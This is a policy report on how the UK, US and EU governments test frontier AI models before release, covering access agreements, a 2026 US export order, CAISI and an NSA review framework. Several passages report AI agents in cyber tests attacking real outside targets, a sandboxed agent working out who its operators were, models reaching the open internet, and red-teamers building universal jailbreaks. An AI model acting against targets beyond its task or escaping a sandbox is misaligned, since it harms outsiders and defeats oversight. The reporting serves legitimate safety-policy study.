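Developers give AISI more access than ordinary customers get. When AISI ran cyber tests on Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI a helpful-only model, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the system that monitors conversations for biological risks. Anthropic had given testers versions of Claude with and without its classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores.

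A tester who can see the classifiers' scores can tell how close a failed attack came to working and improve it. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

In July 2026 AISI also published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. An outside body could not do that work through a public API, because the monitors are not part of any product.

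None of these accounts mentions a developer giving AISI the weights of a closed model. As far as the public record shows, AISI tests closed models while they run on machines that the developer controls. It can test them more thoroughly than a customer can, but only while the developer continues to give it access.

The agreements set no public minimum for the length of a test. Anthropic says its own teams, AISI, the US government and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. It doesn't say how many of those hours were AISI's, so the figure doesn't show whether AISI had longer than the week or so that outside evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

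The rules on publication are not public either, so AISI's practice is the best guide to them. In its first two years, AISI published few results about named models. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, alongside results for 22 anonymised models from 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards. Those attempts uncovered 62,000 harmful behaviours, in what Beaumont says was an exercise AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan. Anonymised results show how fast the field is moving but don't help a buyer choose between products.

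AISI has named models more often since then. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published separate cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

AISI needed Anthropic's permission to evaluate Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and said that its hacking abilities were unprecedented. In AISI's test, it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Without that test, the British government would have had to rely on Anthropic and its partners to tell it what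 the model could do.

### The June export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the US government examine their most capable models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order put the US government ahead of every other partner. Anthropic launched two models on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, went only to trusted partners.

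The US Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control order suspending access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

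The stated reason was national security. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expressing concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to American security. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to control new technologies that its existing lists don't cover. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff.

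Anthropic understood the specific concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique mainly involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the jailbreak with senior officials.

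The US government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic described the jailbreak fairly. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the order made software flaws harder to find and fix, and that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance over rivals, including a Chinese model that anyone could use for free. But a government can reasonably worry about a jailbreak before anyone has used it to do harm, and Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards.

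The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export specialists told Reuters that the Commerce Department might not have the power to issue such an order, because customers use the models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but would comply.

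The Telegraph reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access, and that an anonymous source close to Trump put the chance of an exemption at zero. The British government denied having asked for an exemption, and Britain did not get one. The two accounts may differ over whether officials made a formal request or only raised the problem.

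The US government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, including many of the largest American companies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

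Earlier IT Pro coverage, linked from the site's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the dispute ended with Anthropic tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access. Britain had no part in that settlement, which strengthened the US government's priority for access.

### Whether AISI lost access in June

No public source shows whether AISI lost access to the two models. The order's wording covered AISI's British staff like any other foreign nationals, and it had no published exception for allied governments. Chatham House writes that restrictions on foreign access to AI cyber capabilities extend to safety institutes outside the United States, but it doesn't name AISI. Anthropic said it had disabled the models for "all our customers", which might not include a testing partner with a separate connection.

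AISI probably lost access, because Anthropic would have broken the order by letting a foreign government keep its access. If so, the loss was short, because in July, within about a month of the order, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off.

Even a short loss of access could have come at a bad time. The Stack reports that on the day Fable 5 launched or shortly before, the head of AISI's red team said its cybersecurity testers had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of the model. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found one. The statements can both be true, since AISI hadn't finished. The question behind the order was how well Fable 5's safeguards would stand up to a determined attacker, and an allied government's testers were still working on that question when the order came.

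AISI could have given both sides an independent opinion on whether the reported jailbreak was serious. Nothing published suggests that the Commerce Department asked for one.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

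Anthropic did not directly explain why it hadn't submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. This suggests the US government had some say in who received the model, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was following an instruction or being cautious after June.

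The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. The Financial Times reported that British officials privately feared American developers were becoming more protectionist.

The danger of the model alone does not easily explain the decision. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its "critical" category for cyber capability, and AISI still received it within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch. Anthropic also had more to lose than OpenAI from sharing a model too early. It had been under a US export order two months earlier and was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to military supply chains.

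AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day. If the two 5.1 models are related as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are, they have the same abilities, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. With only the public version, AISI would learn a lot about how well the safeguards work but much less about what the model can do once someone gets past them.

The restriction became broader and more explicit three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber security policy. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White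 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A powerful hacking model can find flaws in government systems, so it makes some sense to fix those flaws before more people have access. But AISI has its own reasons to keep such a model secure, and a delay leaves British systems exposed for longer if the model then goes on sale.

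The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished their own tests when AISI began. They may have, since the request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests. But testing second could leave AISI no time with a model before its release. The June executive order, as Chatham House describes it, asks for 30 days of testing before general release, and a developer could launch the day after the US government had used all 30.

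It is not clear how many models AISI missed. Kelly (2026) treats the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company confirmed to him what it had done with Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The public record shows that AISI got GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1. For the three models launched on 22 September, it shows only the American request.

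The US government withdrew the request in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without offending the Trump administration, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep testing models before release. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change.

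*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Narayan as "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was justified, because the reversal allows companies to share their models with AISI but doesn't oblige them to, and the White House could make the same request again.

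Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such decisions, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The quick reversal in October counts against the strongest version of his view, but a minister had to lobby to restore access that had been routine a few months earlier.

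### The secure facilities a tester needs

In July 2026 AISI discovered a serious incident in its own cyber tests, in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were also involved. AISI (2026) says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the agents caused no real-world harm.

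In a commercial product, the developer's filters and monitors stop many harmful actions. As the incident illustrates, the tester's own facility has to do this once the developer switches them off. AISI had also deliberately given the models internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Internet access makes a test more realistic, because real attackers have it, but it also removes the barrier between simulated and real targets.

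AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly. That requires sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that an agent should not be able to leave, and monitoring that alerts staff in time to stop a run.

AISI already knew that sealing an environment is difficult. In an experiment it described in April, it placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In another exercise, AISI's engineers used frontier models to search the platform for configuration mistakes.

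On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since the incident and the work still to do. According to the update, the changes cover evaluation security, sandboxing and monitoring. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has also studied the same kind of behaviour in simulations, which don't put outsiders at risk. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

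A government tester that uses an API can't fully isolate its facility. The agent's tools and targets can sit in a sealed network, but every step the agent takes requires a call to the developer's machines. Only a tester with the weights can run the whole test offline. Developers could fairly ask to see secure facilities before handing over weights, so AISI's incident may have made such access harder to negotiate. But developers have had similar trouble. In September, Anthropic published a review of four cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed.

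### What more British computing power would have changed

When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, AISI had the staff and enough computing power to test them but lacked permission. Both models ran on machines that Anthropic controlled, so even a public machine ten times the size of Isambard-AI would have had no copy of either to run. The same is true of Mythos 5.1 in September and of any models that developers held back at the White House's request.

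If Anthropic had agreed beforehand to place the weights on a British machine, AISI could have kept running the models after the company switched off its own service. Britain would not have needed to buy more chips for this, because Isambard-AI can already run models with a trillion parameters.

The legal problem would also have remained. The June order applied to any access by a foreign national, so AISI would have had to either stop using the model or defy the order and risk losing the next model. The US government would probably find it easier to block a transfer of weights than remote use, because sending a file to Bristol is much closer to an ordinary export than answering questions over a network. The main doubt about the order's legality was whether remote use counted as an export.

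Britain also could not have trained a substitute during the June order, which lasted 18 days. Isambard-AI would need decades for a training run on the scale projected for mid-2026. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such a model could give the British hospitals, banks and researchers that lost Fable 5 without warning something else to use. It would be much less useful to AISI for assessing Mythos 5.1, whose particular abilities and safeguards depend on how Anthropic trained it.

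Extra computing power would help AISI most if American developers or the US government cut off its access to closed frontier models for a long time. AISI would then depend on open-weight models, which it found to be four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, and larger evaluations of those models would use all the chips it could get. If that lag held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. Such a model would be useful for planning defences over the following year, but would not help during an interruption of a few weeks.

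A British law requiring tests would also have had gaps. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could require a test before a model is sold in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there and could have avoided the test by continuing not to. Nor could a British law have authorised the company to disobey the Commerce Department in June. For access to a model that the US government wants to keep within the United States, AISI needs an agreement with Washington as well as one with the developer.

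## American testing agreements, classified tests and models on government machines

Unlike Britain, the American government has jurisdiction over most leading developers, and its Department of Energy owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, three of the four fastest machines on the Top500. But its testers still rely on agreements much like AISI's, because no federal law requires developers to let the government test a model before release.

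### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some frontier developers.

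CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Of the five developers with the most computing power, only Meta still had no announced agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow joint research and tests before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not announce a minimum length for tests or a right to a model's weights.

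By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the models or the results. Only a few of CAISI's reports are public, including those on its joint tests with AISI in late 2024 and on Chinese models, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the other evaluations were.

In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its owner's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that in the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities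 and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have reported problems privately, or spent its time measuring capabilities instead of attacking safeguards.

CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which gives it access to specialists at other agencies whom it could not afford to employ itself. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises on subjects such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

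### Classified tests and nuclear weapons

When testers use an ordinary API, the developer can see every question, so they can't ask questions based on secret information. Such questions may be the best way to find out whether a model contains dangerous information. CAISI's 2026 agreements therefore support testing in classified environments. A classified network can't send questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network, on either a government machine or a cloud company's classified servers.

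American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone creates them, even outside government, so a private company can't collect realistic test questions or check whether a model's answers are right. From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons, red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and later a newer version, in a top-secret environment. The model ran on Amazon's cloud service for top-secret government work, so the test didn't need a government supercomputer.

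Anthropic and the NNSA then developed a classifier to spot dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The NNSA provided a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier and write several hundred artificial prompts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real attackers would try to disguise their questions, so the classifier could do worse against them.

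The NNSA chose its questions and judged the answers without Anthropic watching. This gave it more independence than testing through an API would have, but it still needed Anthropic to supply the model. The NNSA has not published its specialists' findings, so the public knows about the project mainly from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI went further in 2025 by placing a model on a government-owned supercomputer. In January it announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another "o-series" reasoning model, on Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Running the model there required a copy of its weights. OpenAI did not announce any transfer of its training data or training software.

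Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the model for scientific research on subjects including disease, energy, cyber security and basic physics. OpenAI said the work would also cover nuclear security, and that its own researchers with security clearances would review uses and advise on safety. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists could use the model with secret data.

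Venado has 2,560 GH200 superchips, a little under half as many as Isambard-AI, so the trillion-token evaluation described earlier would take the whole machine about nine days. Because the weights are on its own machine, Los Alamos could technically run such a test without OpenAI watching. It could also fine-tune the model or study its internal activity.

Whether Los Alamos may do those things depends on its contract with OpenAI. The announcements describe the laboratory as a user of the model and don't mention any right to alter it, look for misbehaviour or publish the results. They therefore don't show that Venado gave the government an independent evaluation, although it provided most of the technical means for one. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Los Alamos, made in July 2024, was explicitly for evaluation. It was to test how well GPT-4o could help people with biological laboratory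 work, which didn't require having the weights at Los Alamos.

The model will also become less useful for testing as it ages. An o-series model from 2025 can serve as a fixed baseline, but testing it reveals little about what GPT-6 Astra can do. To keep up, Los Alamos would need OpenAI to send each new model before release.

Venado weakens the argument that developers could never safely place weights on a government machine. Los Alamos has guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s and has cleared staff and classified networks, which CAISI would have to build or borrow. Other agencies may get similar arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The memorandum is also mainly about using the models, though it allows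 for joint testing.

### CAISI's money, staff and computers

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan spread over two years. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which would give CAISI a few dozen people. Its budget could not support many more. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent it all on staff.

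Those sums also limit how much computing CAISI could have paid for. If it did all 40 evaluations in the 20 months after its first agreements, and had about $15 million a year throughout, it spent an average of at most about $620,000 on each, including salaries. The tokens for the worked example would cost up to $850,000 at Claude Opus 4.5's prices. Either CAISI's typical evaluation was much smaller than the worked example, or developers let it use their models for free. Both are likely, and free access would make CAISI depend on developers for computing power as well as for models.

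Little is publicly known about where CAISI runs its tests. Tests through an API run on the developer's machines, but CAISI needs servers for open-weight models and probably needs other agencies' facilities for classified work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a small, highly secure cluster for CAISI, plus access to Energy and Defense Department computers for top-secret work that the Commerce Department can't originate. NIST's existing links with the Energy Department's laboratories could provide such access in the meantime.

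The government asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and standards, but that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has assigned it. IFP's method puts computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million budget. That would buy three to five of the trillion-token evaluations each year on rented H100s, or six through an API at the price above. The $26 million budget includes about $1.8 million for computing, enough for one evaluation on rented chips. IFP's estimate is for a testing body that mostly needs staff, and it may be too low if evaluations keep growing as AISI's studies suggest.

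More money would also help with hiring. At a House hearing in July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". That could bring in people with recent experience in frontier AI, but they might later return to the companies whose models they had tested.

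CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing models before release, led by the NSA. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the route. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the work, in consultation with NIST's director and others.

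These agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A developer that is still building a model can ask for a decision on whether it is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, before attackers have the same tool.

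The order's wording places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public might get the model later still. Chatham House and several news reports instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. The 30 days contain about as many working days as the 20 in the European Union's code of practice, but they are a maximum, so the government can accept less.

An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days. In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse reports, citing Politico, that Trump abruptly refused to sign that draft in May after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The longer period would have made tests more thorough, but it would have held back a developer's product for three months in a market where competitors release new models every few months.

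The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for a new model. The order does not specify whether access means an API, a version without safeguards or the weights. It provides no new money or computing power. Its benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so pre-release testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks still depends on agreements such as CAISI's.

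The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the center could contribute through NIST's director. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement soon after publishing it, while the White House was still working on the order. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

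### What has happened since June

The same report said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the order, though it could continue testing for the government. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to two White House officials. He praised the NSA's expertise in cyber security but argued that published findings help researchers and companies improve their own tests. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, so either the ban had ended or it did not apply to Chinese models.

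The government intervened in two releases before the new scheme was ready. The Commerce Department's export directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, having shown officials the model beforehand. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Transformer found that the testing and briefing had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Early access therefore gave the government technical evidence, but nobody with the power to stop the release had to act on it.

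Officials finished the new framework by the 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this two days later, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Companies that attended a meeting about it on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reports. The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, which the government still decided not to publish. An official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

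Even the companies that commented on a draft of the framework don't have a copy of the final version. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of these talks. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

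Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios reported in August that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security (*Scoop*, 2026). There is no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

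Leaving out open-weight models is a drawback because an early test would be more valuable for them than for closed models. If testers find a problem after release, a company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its filters, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. However, many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to submit them to the NSA, and American testers can download those models as soon as they are released.

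### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes in the government's own tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert checks either decision. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, or the NSA sets up a model badly and gets a low score, the developer could release a dangerous model after tests that made it look safe.

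Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She compares this to how an independent assessor examines a cloud service before the government approves it for its own use.

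She also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Companies could then see why they had or hadn't received a model, and officials would find it harder to favour political allies or the largest firms. The criteria could describe what a partner does and how well it protects a model without revealing any benchmark questions.

The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. They work closely with the agencies that run the benchmarking, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. An assessor could still catch technical errors but might hesitate to challenge an important client. Another review would also use up some of the 30 days unless the assessors worked alongside the NSA.

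There are good reasons for some of the order's design. The NSA attacks and defends computer networks, so it knows more about advanced hacking than CAISI does, and its staff can use classified examples. Published benchmark questions could end up in a model's training data, and developers could use a public threshold to work out how to score just below it. The Congressional Research Service thinks early review could reveal weaknesses sooner, and that sharing information about threats could help infrastructure companies defend themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it, although both statements came before the government restricted the two companies' models later that month.

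Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed red-teaming benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screening threshold, based on a model's capabilities or training compute, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could update the threshold as models improve. A developer could still have some room to avoid testing if its model fell just below the threshold, but the rules would be much clearer than they are now.

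Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after the government had taken Anthropic's models offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right. This pressure probably gets the government more access than the written terms would. But the pressure depends on the officials in charge, and a developer that fears punishment has a reason to hide problems from the government that tests its models. Published rules would give developers a better idea of the consequences of a bad result.

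### What the American government still can't do alone

America's public machines are much larger than Britain's, but they are still too small to replicate the newest models in time. If El Capitan did nothing else and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, a training run on the scale of Grok 4's would take about 11 months. The run projected for mid-2026 would take three and a half to four and a half years. El Capitan is not available full-time for such runs, because the Energy Department bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

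El Capitan could finish the trillion-token evaluation in about 13 hours at 10 per cent utilisation, if it had the weights and suitable software. A lack of computing power should therefore seldom stop the American government from testing a model, even if CAISI can't afford much of its own. But CAISI has no general right to use the Energy Department's machines, and most closed models aren't stored on them.

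The government also lacks a settled legal way to get those copies. Export controls may let it stop a company from sharing a model, as they did in June, but they don't give testers access to it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of very large models to report the results of their safety tests, but did not require them to provide a copy of the model. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A developer that refused to take part today would risk angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but it would not be breaking a federal testing law. Congress is considering bills that would change this.

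Even with the weights, testers would depend on the developer for information about the training data and the finished product. They can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, but this takes time and can affect the model's abilities. Using a helpful-only version from the developer is quicker and makes the results easier to compare with the product.

The agencies that need the results also have trouble getting access to models. According to IFP, CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still didn't have Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic gave it to selected companies for defensive work.

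In an emergency, expertise is harder to obtain than a licence to use a model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". That leaves out CAISI's staff, who include Paul Christiano, formerly a leading alignment researcher at OpenAI. Khan also called the approval process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. This is a fairer description of the decisions in June, when the government had qualified testers and had apparently tested the model, but senior officials decided largely without them.

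## The European Union's power to demand access, and the access it has had

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open a general-purpose AI model for testing, and to fine one that refuses. British and American testers lack this power. By early December there was no public record of such an order. The EU had by then gained access to several models through negotiation, though later than Britain had.

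### What the AI Act allows

The EU's power to demand access comes from the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold slightly above the Swiss model Apertus and below GPT-4. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

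Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep about their models, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. Article 90 lets this group of 60 independent experts send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

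Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. The first ground would be a weak basis for testing every new model, because the Office can use it only after finding the paperwork insufficient.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

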